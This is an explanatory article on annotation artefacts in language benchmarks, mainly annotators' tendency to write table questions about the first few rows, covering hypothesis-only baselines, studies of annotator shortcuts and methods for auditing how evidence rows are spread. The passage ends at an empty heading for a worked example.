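# Annotation artefacts in language benchmarks: how annotators' preference for early table rows skews evaluation data

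## What an annotation artefact is, and how table questions come to have one

A language benchmark is a collection of questions or other small tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. Annotators, who are usually people but sometimes language models, write the questions, label them, or both. An annotation artefact is a pattern in the dataset that comes from how the annotators worked rather than from the task the dataset is meant to test.

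Artefacts matter because models are good at picking up regularities, whatever their source, and because a score depends on which questions are in the set. Annotators who write questions about tables tend to favour the first few rows, which causes trouble in both ways.

### How researchers build a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability nobody can measure directly. In GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve short school mathematics word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer. In table question answering, the task is to answer an ordinary-language question using a given table. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma et al., 2025) separates questions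 that only require finding the right cells from those that also require reasoning over them. In most of the datasets it surveys, the answer is a few words or a number, so exact match works there too.

WikiTableQuestions, an early and much-used table benchmark, was built in the usual way. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, randomly selected Wikipedia tables with at least eight rows and five columns. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote trivia questions about them. For each question, workers received one of 36 prompts meant to make it less trivial, such as a requirement that it involve calculation or contain the word "first" or a synonym. An instruction like that already shapes the data. Other workers then answered the questions from the table, and the researchers kept only answers on which at least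 two workers agreed. About 69% of the questions remained, a total of 22,033 on 2,108 tables.

Pasupat and Liang set aside a fifth of the tables, with their questions, as the test set. They developed their system on the rest, so every test table was new to it. The system answered 37.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for a simple retrieval method. People later quote this percentage of correct answers, called accuracy, and leaderboards rank systems by it.

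The checking step establishes that each question has a clear answer and that the answer is right, but not that the questions, taken together, are a fair selection. A dataset in which every question concerned the first row of its table would pass. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's items as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling even in part. When annotators write questions from scratch, they do the sampling themselves, mostly without thinking of it that way.

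### A table of ten nations

Suppose an annotator receives this medal table, which is invented, and has to write three questions about it.

| Row | Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arvania | 14 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | Belmora | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | Cordell | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | Dravia | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | Estmark | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | Falken | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | Galdor | 4 | 3 | 7 |
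| 8 | Hestria | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | Istaria | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | Jorland | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The annotator writes:

1. How many gold medals did Arvania win? (14)
2. Did Belmora or Cordell win more bronze medals? (Cordell)
3. How many more silver medals did Belmora win than Arvania? (4)

These three questions are clear, their answers are correct, and two of them require a comparison. But a reader could answer all three without seeing any of the rows below Cordell.

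The evidence rows of a question are the rows a reader needs to answer it. They are row 1 for the gold-medal question, rows 2 and 3 for the bronze one, and rows 1 and 2 for the silver one. Evidence rows can include rows that don't contain the answer. The answer to "Which nation won the most silver medals?" is in row 2, but a reader has to check all ten rows to know that.

A region is a part of the input, and this table divides naturally into top (rows 1 to 3), middle (rows 4 to 7) and bottom (rows 8 to 10). The three questions use five evidence rows, counting repeats, and all five lie in the top region. Whether that is a fault depends on the reference distribution, which is how the benchmark's makers say evidence rows should be spread across regions. Position skew is the difference between the actual distribution and this reference. If every row should count equally, the top region should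 supply three evidence rows in ten, or 1.5 of these five. If the questions should instead match those of real users, who may mostly care who led the table, a concentration in the top region may be appropriate.

Three questions are too few to show that an annotator has a habit, and a habit becomes an artefact only when it runs through a whole dataset. Annotators tend to favour the top of tables. *HybridQA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2020) and *QTSumm* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) both report this tendency from the preparation of their own data.

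### Labels that a model could guess from half the input

The term "annotation artefact" became common through a different task, natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to classify the hypothesis as true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral). In the 2010s this was a standard test of language understanding.

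*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs and by far the largest for that task at the time. Some 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more annotators labelled the pair afresh, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases. This was careful work by the standards of the field. MultiNLI, a successor, used the same method on fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

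In 2018, two groups trained models on natural language inference data without the premises. Whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" is true depends on what is in the photo, so a model without the premise, here the photo's caption, should do no better than the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label. With three equally common labels, that baseline is right about a third of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural sentence encoder and covered ten datasets. A model that receives only part of each item is called a partial-input baseline.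 The models' accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | Neural encoder (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Two thirds of SNLI was solvable without doing the task because of how workers write when they have to produce a false or merely possible caption quickly. Gururangan and colleagues looked for words that appeared with one label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" and "no" went with contradiction, as did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Entailed sentences used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral sentences were longer, often because the worker had added a purpose or a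 cause. Some of these patterns probably came from the instructions. The worked example there used a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the possible one.

Poliak and colleagues put a number on such give-away words:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

If a word occurs in 100 hypotheses and 95 of them are contradictions, the ratio is 0.95. A model that has learned this can usually predict the label from that word, without using the rest of the hypothesis or the premise.

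There is some evidence that artefacts appear where annotators write text and not where they only label it, but it is not conclusive. Across the ten datasets, the hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six, with the largest gains on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two for which workers wrote the hypotheses. It did not beat the baseline on three of the five datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs. But it gained 21 points on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older annotations, and Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend by method of construction.

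To test whether models use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and pairs that it got wrong ("hard"), then ran three strong models of the day, with access to both sentences, on each part. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may exist because the hard pairs are harder for reasons unrelated to the cues, but it is about what one would expect from a model that relied on them. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested the cues on other data. A hypothesis-only model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.459 on the JOCI dataset, where guessing gives 0.5, so the habits of MultiNLI's workers were slightly misleading there.

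These datasets are no longer central to the field. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that no paper announcing a large language model, except GPT-3's, had reported a language-inference score, and that the best models they tested reached 80 to 90% on some of the old sets. Researchers still use the hypothesis-only check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29%, where guessing would give 33.3%, so it does not seem to contain simple cues of this sort. Similar effects have been found in multiple-choice tests. Models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question, as *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) recounts.

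Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020) applied the method to tables in *INFOTABS*. They gave workers a Wikipedia info-box instead of a caption and asked for the same three kinds of sentence. Knowing the 2018 results, they argued against ranking models on any single fixed test set and built three. For one of these, experts turned true sentences into false ones, and false ones into true ones, by changing as few words as possible, which makes it harder for a model to rely on wording.

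### Answer cues and uneven coverage

Gururangan and colleagues remarked that an artefact in SNLI does not make any particular item wrong, and the same is true of the medal table. The problem is in the selection, which can go wrong in two ways that need different remedies.

An answer cue is something in the item that lets a model get the answer without doing the task, such as the word "nobody" in a hypothesis. Uneven coverage means that annotators rarely ask about some part of the input. The three medal questions have uneven coverage, so none of them would catch a model that cannot read past row 3. They have no answer cue so far, because the words "How many gold medals did Arvania win?" don't reveal that the answer is 14, and a model without the table would have to guess.

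This changes what a partial-input baseline has to leave out. The 2018 test removed one of two sentences. The nearest equivalent here is to remove the whole table, which would not reveal the problem with the medal questions. Removing only rows 4 to 10 would reveal it, because all three questions could still be answered from the remaining rows.

Uneven coverage becomes an answer cue when a model learns from it. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of tables whose questions nearly all concern the first three rows, and is then asked "Which nation won exactly 12 bronze medals?" about a table of ten nations. Without reading the bronze column, it could guess among all ten and be right one time in ten, or guess among the first three and, if the question follows the usual pattern, be right one time in three. Models learn similar cues from the position of answers in text. In *Look at the First Sentence*,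 Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a model only on passages with the answer in the first sentence. Its score for overlap with the correct answer was 85.8 on test questions of that type and 12.1 on the others.

Whether a position skew acts as a cue depends partly on the model. A model that never trained on the dataset or similar ones has had little chance to learn where the answers tend to be, but the dataset's gap in coverage exists whichever model is tested.

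### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Three models could each score 100% on the three medal questions for different reasons. One reads the whole table correctly, another reads only the first three rows correctly, and a third guesses from the rows near the top and happens to be right. Adding more questions of the same kind would eventually lower the guesser's score, but it would never separate the model that reads all ten rows correctly from the one that reads only three.

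A recent audit found both problems in another kind of benchmark. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined datasets in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to name the step that went wrong. A high score should mean that the model checked the steps against one another. But a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found the faulty step in 95% of runs from one agent system and 100% from another. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% on the second system. The errors in that benchmark were planted artificially, and the planted text was recognisable by its wording. This wording is an answer cue, though it came from the benchmark's construction rather than a question writer's habits.

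On another of the datasets, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 failures (50.3%), but only 36 of those failures were the same. They tied because of the particular mix of failures in the test set. The classifier found 65.7% of the 108 planted errors and GPT-4.1 found 48.1%. Of the 55 failures that arose naturally, the classifier found 20.0% and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. If the test set had contained 55 planted errors and 108 natural ones, the same rates would have given GPT-4.1 about 52% and the classifier about 35%. The mix of failure types affects these scores in the same way that the mix of table regions affects scores on table questions.

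An average always has this weakness, but how much it matters varies by benchmark. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) sorted the items of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into groups on which a given model behaved similarly, then removed items from the over-represented groups and scored the models again. Accuracy barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but it shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often by more than chance would explain. This difference between the benchmarks was not visible in the original accuracy figures.

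## Why annotators keep to some parts of the input

Annotators could favour the top rows of a table for several reasons. Asking about those rows takes less effort, and people read from the top. The examples in the instructions may concern the first row, or one annotator who favours the top rows may write a quarter of the dataset. The top rows may also be more interesting. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and most of the evidence comes from questions about text, not tables.

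Zhao and colleagues noticed the preference for the first few rows during a trial round, when their annotators were five people with professional experience in text summarisation, so it can't be blamed only on careless online workers. The tables weren't long either, since half of those in the finished dataset have ten rows or fewer. Zhao and colleagues gave no count, so the strength of the preference is unknown.

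### Saving effort

Annotators on Mechanical Turk usually earn a fixed sum per task. In the medal table, an annotator who has read as far as Cordell already has enough for three valid questions. Reading the other seven rows would take more time for no extra pay, and the checkers would have no reason to object if the annotator skipped them. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing, which means settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best.

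In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) tried to measure such shortcuts, or heuristics, in one task, multiple-choice reading comprehension. On Mechanical Turk, 73 annotators received opening paragraphs of 50 to 250 words from Wikipedia articles and wrote 1,225 questions with four options each. The researchers paid $4 for each batch of four passages, which they expected to take about 15 minutes. They asked for hard questions that nobody could answer from the passage or the question alone.

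The researchers logged working time and keystrokes, computed six signs of shortcuts, and averaged each sign over all of an annotator's questions. One sign was whether the correct answer matched words in the first or last sentence of the passage. To check that the signs were related to how people think, the researchers also gave 49 of the annotators puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. The tempting answer is that the lamp costs $50, but it costs $25. Puzzle scores correlated moderately with the signs, and most strongly with a measure that combined them.

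Annotators who took one shortcut also tended to take others. About 14% of annotators were in the top quarter on at least four of the six signs, compared with about 4% expected if the signs were unrelated.

Malaviya and colleagues then tested models on partial inputs that should not have been enough to do the task. Guessing gives 25%, but a model without the passage scored 42.4%, one without the question 59.5%, and one with only the first and last sentences of the passage 56.0%. These models did better on questions from the annotators who relied most on shortcuts, and the gap shrank as the researchers widened that group to include annotators who relied on them less. The paper shows the gap as curves and gives no single figure for it.

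It does give figures for a related test. The researchers trained a model on questions from the third of annotators who scored highest on a given sign, and tested it on everyone else's questions. For comparison, they trained a model on the same number of questions from randomly chosen annotators. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Sign of a shortcut | Trained on the heaviest users | Trained on random annotators |
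|---|---|---|
| Little working time | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Little writing | 85.1 | 88.6 |
| Correct option typed first | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Answer in first or last sentence | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| Same words from question to question | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| Copying from the passage | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Combined measure | 83.4 | 86.9 |

Position shows one of the larger gaps, but it is weaker evidence that annotators start at the top than it looks. The measure combines the first and last sentences, because the researchers were drawing on the finding that people recall both ends of a list best. One of the restricted models read only those two sentences, so it was bound to do well on questions answered there. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,982 questions about passages from many other sources, position was the only sign that did not identify annotators with easier questions. They suggest that it works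 better on Wikipedia, where the text is more factual and the first and last sentences are easy to ask about.

Tiredness doesn't seem to explain much of the habit. Signs of it were almost unrelated to how many questions an annotator had already written or to the length of the passage, which points to differences between annotators. Piece rates could plausibly cause the habit, but this is untested here because pay was the same for everyone.

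### Order effects in surveys

Survey researchers have better evidence that position alone can change what people choose. In *Asking about Complex Policies*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2025) randomised the order of the answer options when 6,291 people gave their opinions on 40 issues before the US Supreme Court. Putting an option at the top raised its share by 2.8 percentage points on average. The predicted effect was 17.4 points for people who knew little about the subject and had a long question to read.

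The reason is less certain. *Eye-Tracking Data*, which recorded eye movements during a web survey, describes researchers' common explanation for such effects, that people stop reading after the first few options, as a hypothesis without direct evidence. A later experiment with 84 people, *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, did find that respondents skipped some options and gave others less attention, although the effect on their answers was small. Alternatively, *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* suggests that people may take "top" to mean "first", and "first" to mean "best". If inattention were the only cause, making people pay attention should reduce the effects. Hauser et al. (2016), in *Prior exposure to instructional manipulation*, put an attention check before questions known to produce satisficing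 effects, and the effects stayed the same size.

The survey findings apply only partly to table questions. Position can matter even when the order is random, and it may matter more with long tables on unfamiliar subjects, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over. A survey respondent picks from a short list and may already have an opinion, whereas an annotator invents a question and can use almost any row. This difference could well strengthen the preference for top rows, but that is a guess by analogy.

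### Starting at the top and stopping soon

Careful annotators can also concentrate on the early parts of the input. For *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired workers for conversations about a passage. One worker asked questions, and the other answered them and marked the supporting text. When the researchers divided each passage into ten equal chunks and tracked the first ten questions, they found that early questions mostly concerned the first few chunks and later ones concerned text further down.

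These conversations averaged 15 questions on passages of about 270 words, so the questioners had time to get further down the passage. Zhao and colleagues asked for only two or three queries per table, so someone who read the whole table and then worked down it from the top would still have stopped within the first few rows. The comparison is loose, since a story has an order to follow and a table may not. Asking more questions also doesn't always lead people to use later parts of a passage. In *NOAHQA* (2021), another dataset of conversations about passages, the evidence came overwhelmingly from the first four segments at every stage of the conversation. This may be partly because short passages have few later segments.

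How an interface presents the text probably matters as well. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, compared two large datasets. For MS MARCO, annotators received a question and a list of ten passages to judge, and the answers are concentrated towards the beginning of the passages. For SQuAD 2.0, annotators wrote questions about one given paragraph, and the answers are spread more evenly. But in the original version of SQuAD, Ko and colleagues found 28,263 of 87,599 training answers (32%) in the first sentence, compared with the 20% that an even spread over a five-sentence paragraph would give.

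An earlier experiment tested whether annotators give up on a passage if the answer doesn't come early, which is the obvious explanation for the pattern in MS MARCO. In *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering*, Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues (2020) showed 87 computer science students one snippet of text at a time, usually no more than 130 words, and asked them to mark the words that answered a question. Half the time, the researchers swapped the two halves of the snippet. The marked words were not concentrated near the beginning in either version.

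So people don't always neglect the end of a text, at least when it is short and nothing else distracts them. But these students were looking for the answer to a question they had been given, which gave them a reason to read on that someone who has to make up a question doesn't have.

### Copying the examples

Annotators also take cues from the examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) identified the most common word pattern in the instruction examples for each of 14 benchmarks, then searched the dataset for the same pattern. On average, it appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the items that annotators wrote. In DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, the pattern was "How many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "points", and it appeared in 70% of the examples and 62.5% of the dataset.

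Annotators' questions could match the examples in their instructions because the shared pattern is the natural way to ask. Parmar and colleagues answer that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each resembling its own instructions. They also ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions with and without examples. For questions about how long events last, "How long" made up 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For questions about who or what a word refers to, "What is the name" made up 32% with examples and 8% without. Ten people is very few, but the differences are large. The 38% also suggests that the "How long" pattern comes partly from the task itself.

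Models can come to depend on these patterns. Parmar and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger version of T5, a language model from 2019, only on items that fitted the pattern. Across six of the benchmarks, the smaller version's average score was about 16% lower on items that did not fit the pattern than on items that did. The larger version's average score was about 8% lower.

The study covered only the wording of questions, but a sample question about the first row of a sample table could spread through a dataset in the same way. In HybridQA, whose makers reported the top-row habit, the dominant wording pattern covered 25.7% of the training questions, the lowest share among the 14 benchmarks. Annotators can evidently favour early rows without repeating the same wording much. Instructions can also point directly to a position, as with the WikiTableQuestions prompt that required the word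 "first" or a synonym.

### A few people writing most of the items

An annotator's habits affect a dataset more when that annotator writes a large part of it, which is common. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets with known authorship: MultiNLI, OpenBookQA (questions based on science facts) and CommonsenseQA (questions on everyday knowledge). In CommonsenseQA, five of the 132 annotators wrote about 70% of the questions.

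The researchers trained BERT, a standard language model at the time, to recognise the five most productive annotators of each dataset from their items alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA annotators and 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA annotator, but below 0.5 for the MultiNLI annotators. They then tested how well BERT handled items from annotators who were not in its training data. For each dataset, they held out five small groups of annotators, trained on everyone else, and compared the accuracy with that on a random split of the same size.

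| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Share written by the top five | Change in accuracy on unseen annotators, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | −4.6 to +2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | −9.5 to +6.5 |

All five groups showed a clear, large loss on OpenBookQA. The CommonsenseQA figures varied so much from run to run that they are hard to interpret.

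Geva and colleagues tested whether some annotators simply write harder questions. They held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's items into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had simply been hard, a few examples from the same person should not have helped so much. In MultiNLI the change was marginal, so difficulty probably explains most of the differences there.

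BERT was detecting the annotators' personal style, and nobody checked whether they favoured particular parts of their source material. But one prolific annotator could also skew which positions the questions draw on. OpenBookQA's top annotator wrote 24% of its items. Suppose someone wrote 24% of the questions about ten-row tables and used only the top three rows, while everyone else spread their questions evenly. The top three rows would then supply 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.3, or about 47% of the evidence rows, instead of 30%, and one person's habit would look like a general tendency. Concentration is most extreme when a single language model writes every question.

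### When the top rows are the interesting ones

Annotators may also choose certain rows because those rows contain what most readers would want to know. Many tables put the most important thing first, as a medal table does with the winner, and a table of accounts often ends with the total. The meaning of some questions depends on row order. *FREB-TQA* (2024), a benchmark for testing whether models cope with changes to a table, had to remove questions that might depend on the table's layout by searching for words such as "first", "last", "previous" and "below".

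There is good evidence from text that important content can be unevenly spread through the source itself. In their study of student annotators, Hofstätter and colleagues cut web documents into snippets and showed them in random order, so nobody read a document from top to bottom. Snippets from the beginning were still more likely to be relevant to the search query, though plenty of relevant ones came from further down. This skew came from how people write web pages and what other people search for, rather than from the annotators' reading habits.

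In some material, however, the information needed to answer questions seems to be spread evenly. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) reports that a model's accuracy on written comprehension tests rose roughly linearly as the model received more of the passage.

Annotators may also choose part of a table because its subject is popular. *TempTabQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about time, lists position, selection and popularity as separate biases. It attributes annotators' preference for the Olympics section of an athlete's table to popularity. If that section is near the top, a simple count of rows will make the preference look like a habit of choosing early rows.

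The most direct way to separate habit from interest is to shuffle the rows before the annotators see them. Arvania, the winner in the medal table, might then appear in row 8. If annotators still ask about Arvania, they are interested in the winner, but if they ask about whichever nations landed in rows 1 to 3, they are following position. Random shuffling makes a row's place on the screen independent of its original rank, so the same questions can be counted by either one. Suppose 50% of the evidence rows were in the top three on the screen and 35% were in the original top three, compared with 30% expected by chance for each. Habit would then be the larger influence, though annotators would also have some interest in the leaders.

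Shuffling the rows removes some legitimate reasons for interest, such as wanting to know who came just behind the winner, and an unsorted medal table looks odd. Alphabetical tables avoid this problem. Nobody has a special reason to care about countries beginning with A, so a strong preference for them would be hard to explain by interest. Questions from people who haven't seen the table are also useful, because the layout can't have influenced them. If these people also ask mostly about the leaders, a top-heavy dataset may fairly reflect what users want, though whether it should be top-heavy still depends on the benchmark's purpose.

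It takes different data to tell whether annotators favour early rows to save effort or because they read from the top down. If they are saving effort, logs of working time should show that the fastest annotators keep closest to the top. If they are working down the table, asking each of them for ten questions instead of three should bring in the lower rows.

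## Measuring whether questions are unevenly spread

Annotators' preference for early rows matters to a benchmark only if it shows in the finished dataset, which anyone with the questions and tables can check. The auditor first finds the evidence rows for each question, which is most of the work. The auditor then converts the row numbers to a scale that works for tables of any length, groups them by region of the table, and compares the counts with the reference distribution. Finally, the auditor repeats the comparison for each annotator and for short and long tables.

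### Finding the evidence rows

Measuring how evenly questions are spread across a table's rows is easiest if annotators mark the rows they use. Zhao and colleagues collected such markings for QTSumm, and 89.7% of the markings scored at least 4 for correctness in a quality check. Most datasets have no markings, so the auditor has to reconstruct them.

WikiSQL, a set of about 80,000 questions on Wikipedia tables, has a database query for every question. *An Inner Table Retriever for Robust Table Question Answering* (Lin, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2023) runs these queries to find the cells behind each answer, including every cell that a query counts or adds up. WikiTableQuestions came without queries, so this method doesn't work there. A query can also return fewer rows than a reader needs. "How many nations won more than ten gold medals?" returns rows 1 and 2 of the medal table, but a reader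 who doesn't know that the table is sorted by gold medals has to check all ten rows.

A cruder method is to search the table for the answer. *FREB-TQA* does this by exact match, for questions whose answer is in a single cell. This can fail when the answer appears more than once. In the medal table, the answer to "How many silver medals did Hestria win?" is 6, which also appears in the rows for Dravia and Jorland. A program that stops at the first match would record row 4 instead of row 8. Such errors always record a row above the correct one, so they create the same skew that the audit is meant to detect. If an answer appears in two randomly chosen rows of a ten-row table, the higher of the two is in the top three rows 53% of the time, compared with 30% for a single random row. It is safer to accept a match only in the row that the question names, or to drop ambiguous questions and report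 how many there were.

Answer search also fails when the answer has to be calculated. If a question asks how many more silver medals Belmora won than Arvania, the evidence is in rows 1 and 2, but the answer, 4, appears only in rows 6, 7 and 9. Answer search therefore suits only lookup questions, which have to be separated from the rest. *FREB-TQA* did this with a set of word rules and a language model. When both called a question a lookup, they were right 94% of the time on a hand-labelled sample, compared with about 75% for either alone. After all its filters, *FREB-TQA* kept 6,013 of 8,418 WikiSQL development questions as lookups but only 205 of 2,831 from WikiTableQuestions, so auditing WikiTableQuestions by answer search would leave out most of the dataset.

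A language model can also name the relevant cells, but people need to check its work. *FREB-TQA* used existing labels of this kind for WikiTableQuestions. For 100 of these labels, three annotators judged whether removing the cells would make the question unanswerable. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same annotators reached 0.85 when sorting questions into lookups and reasoning questions, so the difficulty seems to lie in deciding which cells a question needs. With any method, checking a random sample by hand and reporting the error rate for each region is worthwhile, because errors concentrated in one region distort the measurement more than errors spread evenly.

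### Superlatives and questions that name a position

Adding "Which nation won the most silver medals?" to the annotator's three questions about the medal table raises the number of evidence rows from 5 to 15, because answering it requires all ten rows of the table. The top region's share of evidence rows drops from 100% to 53% (8 of 15), even though the original questions are unchanged.

One way to limit this effect is to give every question a weight of one and divide that weight equally among its evidence rows. The top region's share is then (3 + 0.3) / 4, or about 83%. Reporting whole-table questions separately and measuring the skew on the others is clearer still.

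Superlative questions need a second count, of the rows that contain their answers. *FREB-TQA* notes that most tables in these datasets are sorted, which can reveal the answer. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes a model that correctly answered "which nation earned the most gold medals" by excluding the last row and taking the first of the rest, without comparing medal counts. This worked because the table was sorted by gold medals. A row's position can therefore hint at the answer even when a dataset's evidence rows are spread throughout its tables.

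Some questions refer to the table's layout, such as "Which nation is in the last row?" Their wording determines the evidence rows, so they should be counted separately. *FREB-TQA* used a word search to find them, which removed about 10% of the questions from WikiTableQuestions and 3% from TAT-QA, a financial dataset. Its list of 13 words probably catches too many questions. For example, it includes "before", but "Who held the office before 1990?" is about dates, not rows. In *ROBUT*, a set of tests for table models, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) excluded only what they call a small number of questions about absolute position. An auditor can use the word list to find candidates and then read them to check which ones refer to layout.

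If the medal table ended with a totals row, a reader could find the total number of gold medals either there or by adding up ten rows. Both sets of evidence are valid, so the auditor has to choose one rule for such cases and apply it throughout.

### Putting rows on a common scale

Row 5 is near the bottom of a six-row table and near the top of a fifty-row one. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, use a simple conversion, which for row r of a table with n rows is

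x = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

The first row is at 0 and the last at 1. In the medal table, Belmora is at 0.11, Dravia at 0.33 and Hestria at 0.78. Tables with a single row are excluded because that row has no position on this scale.

Zhang and colleagues study whether models notice errors in tables, and they often have to locate several rows at once. They calculate the mean position of the rows and their spread, which is the average distance from each row to its nearest neighbour in the set. The question comparing Belmora and Cordell has a mean of 0.17 and a spread of 0.11, while one comparing Arvania and Jorland has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1. The mean alone would place the second question in the middle of the table, where none of its evidence is. An audit should therefore assign each row to a region before adding up the rows in each region.

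Cutting the scale at 1/3 and 2/3 gives three regions. Dravia and Galdor lie exactly on the cuts, and putting both in the middle region produces the division of three, four and three rows used earlier. The rule for boundaries can have a large effect when the evidence is a stretch of text. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), a study of how search models handle late information, divides long passages into three equal parts and counts a question in two parts if its source text crosses a boundary. As a result, 265,865 questions produce 464,418 labels, with 103,844 for the beginning, 199,742 for the middle and 160,832 for the end. The middle part has two boundaries and the others have one, so these counts are weak evidence of where the questions concentrate. Dividing each question's weight between the parts its source text falls in would avoid the double counting.

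The original row numbers are also worth keeping. An annotator who never goes beyond row 3 has the same habit in every table, but the converted positions will differ between short and long tables.

### Choosing the reference distribution

Counts of questions by table region are hard to interpret until the benchmark's makers have said how the questions should be distributed. The two natural choices are an even spread across the rows and a match with what real users ask, and they serve different purposes.

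An even spread of questions tests whether a model can use the whole table. It is the better choice when any row might matter, as in a table of drug doses or account balances, where a mistake in row 40 is as bad as one in row 1. It also makes the accuracy figures for the regions about equally precise. With 100 questions in the bottom region and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 4 percentage points. With only 30 questions, it would be about 7 points.

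A benchmark whose questions match what real users ask gives a better estimate of how often a model will be useful. If most people who open a medal table want to know who won, a benchmark that gives equal weight to eighth place will misjudge how satisfied they will be. But it is difficult to find out what people ask, and questions written by annotators who are looking at the table can't establish it.

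Karki, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering via Web Extracted Tables and Pipelined Models*, started from the questions instead. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.75 per question to report five recent questions from their browser histories, each with its answer and the page where they found it. The answer did not have to come from a table. Computer science students then looked for a web page with a table that contained the answer, extracted the table and wrote a database query that returned the answer. If any step failed, they discarded the question.

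The workers could not have chosen a question because of its place in a table, since the table came later. An auditor can also use the queries to trace the evidence rows. For an audit of a table benchmark, the queries are much closer to what people really ask than questions written on request.

The dataset is still a filtered sample. In a trial, workers reported so many questions about sports and weather that the researchers banned both subjects, which made the dataset more varied but less representative of what people search for. The students removed any question for which they found no usable table, and their choice of tables could have brought back a preference for answers that are easy to spot. The process was also expensive, so the dataset has only 341 questions. Even if all of them were suitable, a region's share of about a third would have a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Some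 tables list facts about one person or thing, with each row giving an attribute such as a date of birth, so a preference for certain rows in these tables is a preference for certain facts.

For a user-facing benchmark, the best reference distribution probably comes from logs of the product where the model will be used. If those aren't available, an even spread is easier to defend than a guess about users, and the makers can reweight the results later if they learn the pattern of use. They should choose the reference before they see the counts, because afterwards they could find one to justify almost any skew.

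### A worked example

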